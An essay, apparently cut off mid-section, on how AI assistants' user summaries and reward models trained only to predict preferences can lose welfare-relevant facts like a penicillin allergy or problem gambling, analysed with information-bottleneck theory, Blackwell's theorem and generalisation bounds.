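# What summaries of users lose when they are trained only to predict preferences

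## User summaries, preferences and welfare

AI assistants and recommender systems that serve the same person for months keep a record of that person, and the record is almost always shorter than what the person said and did. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday, while planning a holiday, that penicillin gives her hives. On Friday, in a new conversation, she asks what to take for a sinus infection. Doctors often prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for bacterial sinus infections. The assistant can take her allergy into account only if the record includes Monday's remark.

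Some systems learn what to keep in a user summary by checking how well the summary predicts which answers the user will like. Such a summary may well omit a penicillin allergy, because the allergy has little to do with whether the user likes short answers or long ones.

### Four kinds of summary, and why systems use them

The record, or summary, comes in four forms. A user vector is a list of numbers that represents one user inside a model. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make one: a model can learn a vector for each user's ID, or an encoder can compute it from the user's past choices. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they record an allergy. A written profile holds the same sort of information in ordinary text. In *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, Nam, Wan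 and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write such profiles. Users can read and correct them, and the profiles also work when pasted into the prompt of a different company's model.

Stored memory is what a product carries over from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's version started in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the model mostly wrote when given a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that since April 2025 a background process has also used past chats to build a picture of the user. Finally, in a compacted conversation, a summary has replaced the older turns so that the model can continue working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* tells developers to write their own summarising prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs", which fairly describes the Friday problem.

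Developers shorten user histories partly to save money. OpenAI could offer its newer memory to free users only after cutting the computing needed to serve them about fivefold. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and their performance suffers well before that limit. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes "context rot", the finding that models recall details less accurately as the text in front of them grows. Nam and colleagues also point out that old conversations can make a model worse at predicting what a user wants when the new conversation is on another topic.

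Privacy is another concern, and it is strongest for the facts at issue here. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company turns its improved memory off by default in its healthcare product and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises consumers to explicitly save anything they want ChatGPT always to keep in mind. Someone who mentions an allergy in passing while planning a holiday probably won't think to do that.

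### How a model learns from choices

Most training data about preferences consists of comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The system stores the prompt, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and sometimes the person's identity. Dong and colleagues note that standard practice then discards the identity by merging everyone's judgements, for example by majority vote. There is little documentation of how companies gather these comparisons. Nathan Lambert reports in his online textbook, the RLHF Book (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), that as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

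A reward model turns the comparisons into scores, which developers then use to train or steer an assistant. The usual method goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write q for the prompt, a and b for the two answers, and r for the score. The Bradley-Terry model says:

P(user picks a over b) = σ( r(q, a) − r(q, b) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The predicted chance depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the gap is 1, and 90% if the gap is 2.2. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over them.

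This works badly when people disagree. Take one user who picks the short answer nine times in ten and another who picks the long answer nine times in ten. A single score can do no better than a tie, so the model predicts a coin toss for both of them and is wrong about both. Such disagreement is common. Dong and colleagues looked at a set of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts and found that, among five annotators, at least one dissented on 49% of the comparisons. The remedy is to give the reward model a summary of the user, Z, as a further input:

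P(user picks a over b, given Z) = σ( r(q, a, Z) − r(q, b, Z) )

Now the gap between short and long can be +2.2 for one user and −2.2 for the other, and both predictions come out right.

Nam and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the summariser that produces Z. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the second formula gives to the user's actual choice, so a sentence in the profile raises the reward if it makes that choice easier to predict. A fact about the user that changes both scores equally, or changes neither, does not affect the reward. "Allergic to penicillin" is such a fact if hardly any of the comparisons concern antibiotics.

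Four letters are enough to keep track of this:

| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | User history | Everything the system has observed, Monday's remark included |
| Y | Preference label | On Wednesday she picked the shorter of two answers |
| W | Welfare variable | She is allergic to penicillin |
| Z | Summary | "Likes short, plain answers; planning a trip" |

Many real user summaries aren't trained only to predict preferences. OpenAI, for example, evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it recalls facts, respects constraints such as a vegetarian diet and stays current as time passes. A summary trained only to predict preferences is the limiting case, and it's worth studying because it is simple enough to reason about. Deployed systems differ from it to varying degrees, and outsiders often can't tell by how much.

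### Measuring what a summary holds

To ask how much of W survives in Z, one needs a measure of information. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits:

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Suppose 10 users in 100 are allergic to penicillin. Then the entropy of a user's allergy status is H(W) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. This is less than the 1 bit of a fair coin flip because guessing "not allergic" is right for 90 users in 100.

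Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from knowing another:

I(W; Z) = H(W) − H(W | Z)

If the summary contains only the note "has reacted badly to a medicine", it is true of 20 of the 100 users, including all 10 with the allergy. Half of those 20 have the allergy, so one bit of uncertainty remains for them, and none remains for the other 80. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits, so the note provides 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.27 bits of information about the allergy. If the note is instead "likes short answers", which is true of 50 users, 5 of them allergic, the allergy rate is one in ten with or without the note, so the mutual information is zero.

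These quantities are used to define sufficient summaries and the information bottleneck, which specify exactly what a summary can drop without predicting worse. But they measure only uncertainty and don't account for harm. An allergy that affects one user in a thousand has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, so a summary that omits it loses almost nothing by this measure, though the omission could still harm a user who has the allergy.

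### Why a choice is an imperfect guide to welfare

There are several reasons to doubt that people's choices reveal everything about what is good for them. If they don't, a summary could predict Y well and still not cover W.

People often choose without knowing what they are choosing. An assistant might offer two answers, a short one that recommends asking the doctor for amoxicillin and a longer one that first asks about allergies. A user who is allergic to penicillin but doesn't know that amoxicillin is a penicillin could easily prefer the short one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes an orphan brought up to be a monk, who can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what those other lives are like, so his choice is very weak evidence of which life would go best for him.

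People also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of chips. The host doesn't know whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The paper presents a mathematical model of an online platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. In the model, each user has a considered self and an impulsive one.

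Suppose each item is worth 2 to the user's considered self while interest lasts, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and interest lasts five items on average. The net gain is 5 if the user leaves when interest ends. After that, only impulse keeps the user there. If each item has a 50% chance of triggering the impulse to see one more, the user overstays by one item on average, so the session runs to six items and the gain falls to 4. At 80%, the session runs to nine items and the gain falls to 1. At 90%, a visit leaves the user worse off on average, and a user who foresees this stops coming. Until then, the platform's logs show engagement rising. They would show the same if better content had held the user's interest for longer, so engagement alone can't distinguish the two cases. This is theory rather than measurement, but the model produces this result without assuming that anyone is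 greedy.

Tastes also change. Lambert's lecture notes on preference data (*Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book) list drift "during and after labeling" among the known problems, along with dependence on context and framing. Dong and colleagues think people's self-consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

Other goals never appear among the options. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. A log of a user's mornings would look like a run of satisfied preferences. It would omit the wish not to live as an addict, because that is never an option on any single morning.

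A more sophisticated model of choice may not solve these problems. The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of a more general assumption called Boltzmann rationality, which holds that people choose what is best for them, with some random error. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that human error is often systematic. A model that allows only for random error will count systematic errors as preferences. Learning people's biases together with their preferences might help, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that suggests this would be hard. The same behaviour fits many combinations of preference and bias, even the absurd one in which a person is trying to frustrate their own wishes, and more data of the same kind won't settle which combination is right.

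### The dispute over preference and welfare

People who build recommender systems have mostly treated the gap as small. They usually evaluate these systems by click-through rates and similar measures, which, as *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) puts it, treat behaviour as the "ground truth for user satisfaction". In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) challenge the standard justification, which is that a recommender estimates people's preferences and so finds items that are good for them. They argue that this is a claim about welfare, and that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Instead, it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. Their argument shows that, without such an account, accuracy at predicting clicks is no evidence that recommenders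 make people better off, though it doesn't show that they make people worse off.

There is a serious case for relying on people's choices. Economists turned to choices because they can be observed, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure. There is a moral argument too, since anyone who sets aside what people choose in favour of what is good for them has to decide what that is. The economist Robert Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, thinks that most attempts to correct people's choices implicitly assume an "inner rational agent", a consistent self with settled preferences underneath the mistakes, for which psychology offers no evidence. He discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment differently depending on whether they were told its final payout or its interest rate. The experimenters took the payout version as showing what people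 who misunderstood compound interest really wanted. Sugden replies that both are ordinary ways to describe an investment, and that neither is the correct one.

This is a good objection in cases like the chips, where someone has to say which self counts, but it has much less force in the allergy case. Sugden allows that some corrections "may be unexceptionable", and gives the example of a woman who picks a yellow box because she misremembers what is in it. A user who picks the amoxicillin answer without knowing that amoxicillin is a penicillin makes the same kind of mistake. Sugden's position also doesn't obviously favour summaries trained on choices, because it defends people's opportunity to choose, and a system that predicts the choice and acts on the prediction may reduce that opportunity.

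In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) separates the preferences people have from the ones they would form with accurate information and some thought, and defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying only the latter. On that view, the allergy matters because it changes what the user would want. Fumagalli also describes a more modest position, on which preferences are only evidence of welfare, and are reliable when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. This position seems the most useful here because it implies that we should trust Y more for the tone of an answer than for the choice of an antibiotic.

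None of this justifies an assistant in overruling users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one can hold a demanding theory of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference. An assistant that remembers the allergy can mention it and let the user decide, which is hard to object to on grounds of autonomy. Recording a user's drinking is more contentious, because someone has to decide that it belongs in a file about the user's welfare.

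But that argument applies only if the summary still contains the fact. A summariser rewarded for predicting choices keeps whatever in X helps predict them. It might keep the allergy because it happens to help, or because the summary has room for it, but the training doesn't reward keeping it for the user's sake. The question is therefore what happens to W when a summary is trained on Y alone.

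## The theory of what a preference-only summary loses

Information theory answers that question exactly for one idealised summary: the shortest one that predicts the user's choices as well as the full history does. An invented example is enough to follow the argument. A sports app sends the same betting offer to three kinds of user:

| Users | Share of all users | Chance of clicking |
|---|---|---|
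| Casual fans | 80% | 0.2 |
| Keen bettors | 18% | 0.9 |
| Problem gamblers | 2% | 0.9 |

Keen bettors enjoy betting and can afford it, while problem gamblers have lost control of their betting. Y is whether the user clicks, and W is whether the user is a problem gambler. We assume that the history X always reveals the user's group, perhaps through late-night deposits or a message about borrowing money for rent, and ignore everything else in it.

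### Sufficient and minimal summaries

Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a target if it predicts the target as well as the full data does. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a coin. To estimate its chance of landing heads, one needs only the number of heads in the tosses so far, and can forget their order. When the target is a user's choice, the condition is:

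I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X)

In the example, 34% of all users click, so there are 0.9248 bits of uncertainty about whether a user clicks. Knowing the user's group reduces this to 0.6713 bits on average. The history therefore provides 0.2535 bits about the click, and a sufficient summary must provide the same amount.

*Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) points out that a complete copy of the history also meets this condition. Such a copy doesn't summarize anything. The minimal sufficient summary is the coarsest one that still meets the condition. One can compute it from any other sufficient summary, and among sufficient summaries it has the lowest I(X; Z), which measures how much of the history the summary preserves.

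The minimal sufficient summary has exactly one group for each distinct p(y|x), the chance of choice y given history x. A sufficient summary can't merge histories with different p(y|x). If it put fans and keen bettors in one group, for example, it would have to predict a single click rate for both, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, and the full history would predict better. Merging histories with the same p(y|x) does not harm the predictions, because the merged group has that same click rate. The minimal sufficient summary in the example therefore has two groups, one for fans and one for bettors of both kinds.

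A reward model predicts choices between many pairs of answers, whereas the app predicts a single click. For a reward model, p(y|x) therefore stands for the list of predictions for all the comparisons, and the minimal summary merges two histories only if all their predictions match. With enough comparisons about antibiotics in the training data, even a minimal summary would keep a penicillin allergy, as long as allergic users chose differently from everyone else. But allergic users who don't know that amoxicillin is a penicillin would choose the same answers about it as everyone else.

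### How much about welfare goes missing

The loss about W has a simple formula:

I(W; X) − I(W; Z) = I(W; X | Z)

The right-hand side is the information about W that the history adds for someone who already has the summary. The formula comes from expanding the total information that X and Z give about W in two orders. Starting with the summary gives I(W; Z) + I(W; X | Z), and starting with the history gives I(W; X) + I(W; Z | X). These totals are equal, and I(W; Z | X) is zero because the system computes Z from X, so someone who has the full history learns nothing new from the summary. Rearranging gives the formula, which holds for any summary, whatever its training objective.

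With no record of the user, the uncertainty about problem gambling is 0.141 bits, and the full history removes all of it. None of the fans are problem gamblers, so the minimal summary leaves no uncertainty about them. One in ten bettors is a problem gambler, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty for each bettor. Bettors make up 20% of users, so the average loss is 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.094 bits. The summary keeps the other 0.048 bits, about a third of the information in the full history about problem gambling. It raises the estimated chance that a bettor has a gambling problem from 2% to 10%, but doesn't show which bettors have one.

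This table compares the minimal summary with some alternatives:

| Groups that the summary keeps apart | Size (bits) | Information about clicks | Information about problem gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem gamblers / everyone else | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| Fans / all bettors (the minimal summary) | 0.722 | 0.253 | 0.048 |
| All three | 0.816 | 0.253 | 0.141 |

In the second row, a bare flag for problem gambling is about a fifth of the size of the minimal summary and holds all the information there is about W. So the minimal summary loses information about W because it uses its bits for something else, not because it lacks room.

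How much information about welfare the summary keeps depends on how welfare is related to choices. If the penicillin allergy is equally common among users with every pattern of choices, then I(W; Z) is zero and the minimal summary loses all information about the allergy. If allergic users happened to prefer longer answers, the summary would keep a little information about the allergy, but only because the two are correlated.

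Problem gambling in the example affects choices, but in the same way as a harmless taste for betting. The summary therefore keeps only what the two have in common, so it can't be used to tell them apart. This case seems more worrying in practice than the allergy, because a developer who checked whether the summary "contains information about problem gambling" would find that it does.

In a third kind of case, welfare has a weak effect of its own on clicks. Suppose problem gamblers click with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. Their p(y|x) now differs from that of the keen bettors, so a sufficient summary has to distinguish the two groups and keeps all 0.141 bits. But the distinction improves click predictions very little, so a system under any pressure to be brief may drop it.

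### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) described this pressure mathematically in *The information bottleneck method*. The older theory of compression gives the number of bits needed to store a signal within a tolerated level of error, but only after someone has decided which errors matter. Tishby and his colleagues used a second variable to determine which errors matter. For example, one can compress a recording of speech to preserve the transcript or the speaker's identity, and these require different parts of the signal. In a preference-only summary, the second variable is the user's choice.

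The method looks for the summary that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term is the size of the summary, and the second rewards it for predicting Y. The number β is how many bits of size the designer will accept for one more bit about Y. If β is 1 or less, the best summary is an empty one, because each bit about Y takes up at least one bit of size. As β grows without limit, the solution approaches the minimal sufficient summary. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write the same objective, up to a constant, as I(X; Z) + β I(X; Y | Z). This form has a penalty of β for each bit that the summary loses about choices, but no penalty for I(W; X | Z), the bits lost about welfare.

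Few summarisers optimise this formula directly, but ordinary practice comes close. A developer might limit the summary's size and then train for the best predictions. Tishby and colleagues note that this problem is equivalent if the limit is on I(X; Z). The reward that Nam and colleagues use, the log-probability of the user's actual choice, corresponds to the second term.

In the version of the example where problem gamblers click with probability 0.95, separating fans from bettors takes 0.722 bits and provides 0.258 bits about clicks, so it is worthwhile once β exceeds 0.722 / 0.258, or about 2.8. Splitting the bettors into keen bettors and problem gamblers takes another 0.094 bits but adds only 0.00044 bits about clicks, so it is worthwhile only if β exceeds about 213. For every β between 2.8 and 213, the best grouping merges problem gamblers with keen bettors, even though their behaviour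 differs.

These thresholds apply to fixed groupings, in which a given history always gets the same label. Achille and Soatto (2016) observe in *Information Dropout* that a summary with some randomness can score better on this objective than any fixed one. In the example, labelling a few randomly chosen problem gamblers starts to improve the score at a β of about 164, which is somewhat lower than the threshold for fixed groupings but still far above 2.8. Tishby and Zaslavsky describe the general pattern, in which the best summary gains new distinctions at particular critical values as β rises.

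Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that the best summary must take. The probability of giving history x the label z is

p(z|x) = p(z) exp( −β D[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ] ) / (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how much worse predictions of a user's clicks become when they use the group's click rate instead of the user's own. D is 0.02 bits for a problem gambler placed among the bettors and 2.0 bits for a fan placed there. The formula has no term for how much the mistake might harm the person. The history enters the formula only through p(y|x). When both kinds of bettor click with probability 0.9, they get the same label probabilities at every β, so increasing the summary's budget will not separate them.

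When the click rates do differ, the split can provide up to a hundred times as much information about Y if Y is the user's response to the next hundred offers instead of one. It still uses only 0.094 bits, so it becomes worthwhile at a much lower β. A small behavioural difference that isn't worth keeping to predict one choice can be worth keeping to predict a long run of them. Designers who can only observe choices therefore have a reason to train on long runs, though doing so won't help the summary retain the allergy.

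### When one summary is better for every decision

A summary matters to the user because of how an assistant acts on it. Suppose the assistant sees a summary, chooses an action, and receives a payoff that depends on the action and on W. One summary might be better than another for some decisions and worse for others. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one summary is at least as good as another for every decision.

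A summary Z₁ is a garbling of Z₂ if one could produce Z₁ from Z₂ by adding noise, without looking at W. Blackwell's theorem states that Z₂ allows at least as high an expected payoff as Z₁ in every decision about W if and only if Z₁ is a garbling of Z₂. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) introduced the comparison, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that doesn't require a finite number of outcomes.

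If Z₁ is a garbling of Z₂, someone who has Z₂ can do at least as well in any decision as someone who has Z₁. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that they can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have done with Z₁. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove the converse geometrically. The patterns of behaviour that Z₂ makes possible form a convex set. If Z₁ is not a garbling of Z₂, it makes possible some pattern outside this set, and a plane separates that pattern from the set. The coefficients of the plane define a decision in which Z₁ gives a strictly higher payoff.

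Any summary is a garbling of the history it came from, meaning that it adds no information. An assistant that makes the best possible use of its input would therefore do at least as well with the full history as with any summary, for every decision. Real models don't make the best possible use of long inputs, which is a large part of the case for compression.

For a yes-or-no fact such as problem gambling, Blackwell showed that the comparison reduces to two kinds of error, missed cases and false alarms. An app with the full history can avoid both. With the minimal summary, it can catch every problem gambler only by flagging every bettor, which produces nine false alarms for each real case.

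A summary can hold more bits about a user, even about the user's welfare, and still be less useful for a particular decision. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which a person uses a signal about which of three states holds to choose between two actions. One action yields a reward of 1 in the second state, the other yields 1 in the third, and neither yields anything in the first. The best use of a signal that provides 0.66 bits about the state yields an average reward of 3/8, while the best use of one that provides only 0.31 bits yields 1/2. The 0.66-bit signal is especially good at identifying the first state, where neither action yields a reward.

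### A limit on the cost of the loss

The number of bits lost does put a ceiling on the damage. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then the average payoff that an assistant gives up by using the summary in place of the history satisfies

loss ≤ √( I(W; X | Z) / 2 )

with the information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, credit this bound to Györfi and colleagues and prove a wider family of such bounds. The argument goes as follows.

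An assistant that has only the summary could pick a history at random from those that fit it, then do whatever would be best for that imagined history. In the betting example, it would treat nine bettors in ten, chosen at random, as keen bettors and the tenth as a problem gambler. The best policy for the summary does at least as well as this crude one, so if the crude policy loses little, the best one does too.

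The crude policy differs from acting on the real history only in how the history is related to W. Among users with summary z, the real history and W have the joint distribution p(w, x|z). The imagined history is independent of W among these users, so the joint distribution is p(w|z) p(x|z). When a payoff lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions can't differ by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any one event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(D/2), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Here D is by definition the mutual information between W and X among users with summary z. Averaging over all the summaries gives the bound, because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

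In the original example, the minimal summary loses 0.094 bits, or 0.065 nats, so the bound is √0.0325, or about 0.18. The true worst case is much smaller. The best way to reconstruct the full record from the summary is to label every bettor as keen, which is wrong for 2% of users, so no decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.02 on average. This is an instance of what statisticians call deficiency, which measures how far one source of information falls short of reproducing another. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) explains how deficiency limits how much results can differ between the two sources.

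The square-root bound is tighter when the evidence only slightly favors one answer. If the odds of a fact are 50 to 50 without the history and 55 to 45 with it, a summary that drops this evidence loses 0.005 nats. With a payoff of 1 for guessing right, the bound is √(0.005/2) = 0.05, which equals the real loss in expected payoff. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) uses Pinsker's inequality in the same way and gives a construction showing that its bound is of the right order.

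*Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) proves a bound without the square root, which can be better for rare facts that the full history completely determines. If the full history allows perfect decisions and the loss from an error is at most 1, the bound limits the loss to three times the lost information in nats. That gives 0.195 for the betting example, which is no improvement. But if the summary loses a thousandth of a nat, the limit is 0.003, compared with 0.022 from the square-root bound.

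### Who bears the loss

All of these bounds concern averages over users, which can hide large losses for some users. Suppose the app can show a user either the betting offer or a tool for setting a spending limit. The offer is worth 1 to fans and keen bettors and 0 to problem gamblers. The tool is worth 1 to problem gamblers and 0.5 to everyone else. With the full history, the app can give every user a payoff of 1.

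With the minimal summary, the app must treat all bettors alike. Showing them the offer gives an average payoff of 0.9, and showing them the tool gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so an app that maximises the average payoff shows the offer. The average over all users falls only from 1 to 0.98, but the entire loss falls on 2% of users, whose payoff drops from 1 to 0.

If the offer is more harmful to problem gamblers, the loss shifts from them to the keen bettors. Suppose the payoff for problem gamblers is −10. Showing the offer to all bettors then gives −0.1 on average, so the app switches to the spending tool. Problem gamblers are now as well off as with the full history, but the keen bettors each lose 0.5, and the average loss over all users rises to 0.09. A cautious assistant can protect vulnerable users without knowing who they are, but it does this by treating many other people as vulnerable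 too.

The comparison itself can take into account how errors are distributed across groups. Van Rooyen compares two noisy reports about people in two groups. The first is equally noisy for both groups, while the second is perfect for one group and twice as noisy as the first report for the other. On the natural version of the task, the two reports give equally good results on average. Van Rooyen then requires decisions to have the same error rates in both groups, a fairness condition called equalised odds. This makes the uneven report as useless as no report at all, because the only decision rules that meet the condition ignore it. The average does not show this difference between the reports, and it barely shows the lost 2%.

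### One summary for many purposes

A summary can be required to be sufficient for welfare as well as for choices, but if this must hold for every possible W, the summary has to be lossless. Suppose a summary merges two different histories, and let W be which of the two the user has. The history determines W but the summary doesn't, so the summary is not sufficient for that W. A summary that is sufficient for every W therefore can't merge any histories. It can still save space by removing redundancy, as a zip file does, but the entire history must be recoverable from it.

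A summary doesn't need to answer every conceivable question about a user, since most differences between histories matter to no one. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) works out how large a single summary must be to predict a whole family of targets. Two histories are equivalent if every target in the family has the same probabilities given either of them, and M(X) is a label for the class of equivalent histories that a user's history X falls into. To predict every target as well as the full history does, a summary needs a minimum of H[M(X)] bits. Accepting a loss of δ bits on the targets reduces this minimum by exactly δ bits.

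Keeping only the relevant information can make a record much shorter. Recording a hundred tosses of a fair coin takes 100 bits. If no question of interest depends on the order of the tosses, the number of heads is enough, and recording it takes about 4.4 bits. Dubois and colleagues trained a general image compressor on this principle. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG did, without making the images harder for a model to classify.

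In the betting app example, if the family consists of clicks and problem gambling, M(X) distinguishes all three groups and takes 0.816 bits, compared with 0.722 for clicks alone. An extra 0.094 bits per user would therefore have prevented all the loss of information about problem gambling. More generally, a yes-or-no fact that is true of one user in a hundred takes about 0.08 bits, so a hundred such facts, if independent, take about 8 bits, or about as much as one typed letter. These figures assume ideal coding across many users, and a written profile would need far more room, at least for the users to whom the facts apply. Even so, they make it hard to argue that a summary has no room for information about welfare.

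Naming the family is difficult. If a developer lists clicks, allergies and gambling, the summary will be good for those three, but the guarantee doesn't cover a user's eviction or pregnancy if that later turns out to matter. Dubois and colleagues face a similar problem with images, since one rarely knows all future uses in advance, so they list what doesn't matter instead. Cropping a photograph slightly or changing its brightness rarely affects what anyone wants to know about it, so the compressor can discard those differences safely.

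It is much less clear what one could safely discard from a user's history. A sudden increase in typing errors might be a sign of illness, even though such errors usually look like noise. The times at which someone sends messages are closely related to how well that person sleeps, though they are irrelevant to most requests. People could probably agree that a few transformations are harmless, such as rewording a message without changing its meaning, but these would reduce the space needed by far less than a factor of a thousand. Most of the savings would have to come from deciding which facts are worth keeping, and the mathematics requires those decisions to be made beforehand.

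### Sufficient summaries that are not minimal

The summary in the betting example loses information because it must both predict choices and be as small as possible. If it only had to predict choices, it wouldn't need to lose anything, since the three-way summary and a complete transcript both predict clicks just as well as the minimal summary.

Achille and Soatto point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss function in deep learning, pushes a network towards sufficient representations but does not explicitly push it towards minimal ones, so they add a penalty on I(X; Z). They also note that trained networks may keep details that are irrelevant to the task, even in their top layers. A user vector of several hundred numbers can hold vastly more than the 0.8 bits in the betting example, so it could retain a good deal of information about welfare by accident. Experiments are needed to determine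 how close trained networks come to minimal summaries.

A short written profile is under more pressure, since its length limit forces the summariser to choose between facts. But a length limit doesn't make the profile minimal either. If a profile has room for ten sentences and six are enough to predict the user's choices, the theory doesn't determine what goes into the other four. One of them might mention penicillin, or they might all just restate the first six.

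The theorems also describe only what an ideal reader could learn from a summary. If the profile mentions the user's penicillin allergy, I(W; Z) is high whether or not the assistant uses that fact when she asks about her sinus infection. If she never mentioned the allergy and nothing else in her history hints at it, I(W; X) is zero and no summary of that history can contain information about it.

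## The theory of what compression gains

An ideal assistant would never do better with a summary than with the full history, so the case for compression depends on the imperfections of real systems. A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, training an assistant against it brings out its mistakes, and the choices often contradict one another. Each problem supports an argument for compression, but the argument from limited data is the strongest, and the one from contradictions applies poorly to summaries of users.

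### Learning from few choices

A model usually predicts the choices in its training data better than new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between its average loss on new data and its average loss on the training data. A summary can narrow this gap because it leaves fewer distinct cases to learn about. If a developer has 1,000 recorded choices and the summary sorts users into 1,000 types, there is about one choice per type, and a model can easily fit a chance choice as if it reflected a stable preference. With ten types, there are about 100 choices per type.

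Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose the developer fixes the method of summarising before collecting n training examples. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

gap ≤ √( (I(X; Z | Y) + 1) / n )

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information the summary holds about the history beyond what the choice reveals. It equals I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z), the size of the summary minus the part that helps predict the choice. The 1 accounts for sampling error that remains even when the summary contains nothing irrelevant. The proof counts cases, much as in the example of user types. For each choice, the summary has roughly 2 to the power I(X; Z | Y) typical values, and the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of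 that number.

An earlier bound, conjectured by Shwartz-Ziv and others, had 2 to the power I(X; Z) in the numerator, so ten extra bits in the summary would have required about a thousand times as much data. In the newer bound, ten irrelevant bits add only ten to the numerator.

By this measure, a fact about welfare that doesn't affect choices is waste, but the waste is small. In the betting app, distinguishing problem gamblers from keen bettors raises I(X; Z | Y) from 0.47 to 0.56 bits, and by the rough form of the bound, about 6% more training data would make up for that. The bound therefore gives developers little reason to leave out a single flag, though it does give them a reason to leave out large amounts of detail.

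The theorem fails if the developer trains the summariser on the same choices. An encoder could memorise the label of every history in the training set and output only that label. Its output would be tiny and its training loss zero, but its predictions for new users would be worthless. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit a counterexample of this kind to Hafez-Kolahi and others, and their main theorem adds a term to deal with it:

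gap ≤ √( (I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S) + 1) / n )

Here φ is the summariser, S is the training set, and I(φ; S) measures how much the summariser depends on the particular examples in that set. I(φ; S) is zero for an off-the-shelf language model used without further training, provided its earlier training data were independent of S, and positive for a summariser trained on users' choices, like that of Nam and colleagues.

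The extra term seems to matter in practice. Across 540 image classifiers, the correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.71 for an estimate of the first term alone and 0.85 for the two together. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the extra term is never larger than the number of bits needed to write down the model's parameters. They also propose a related measure that requires no test data. One trains on the first part of the data, records the loss on the next part before training on it, and repeats this until the data runs out. The measure is the sum of these losses minus the final model's loss on the same data, and its correlation with the gap was over 0.9 on two standard image collections. Both results imply that the summary has to be short and the rule that produces it has to be simple.

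Other researchers have extended the 2023 bound to every layer of a network (*IBNorm*, 2025) and to language-model reasoning (*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, 2025). A developer could not rely on any of these results as a guarantee. According to *Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023), the bounds behind existing bottleneck methods are vacuous in real-world settings, meaning they permit errors as large as any that could occur.

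### The dispute over compression in deep networks

The bound shows that compression can help a model generalise. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby went further and claimed that deep networks compress without being explicitly trained to, and that they generalise well because of it. In their account, a network first learns to fit the labels and then, in a second phase, discards information about its inputs that it doesn't need to predict the labels.

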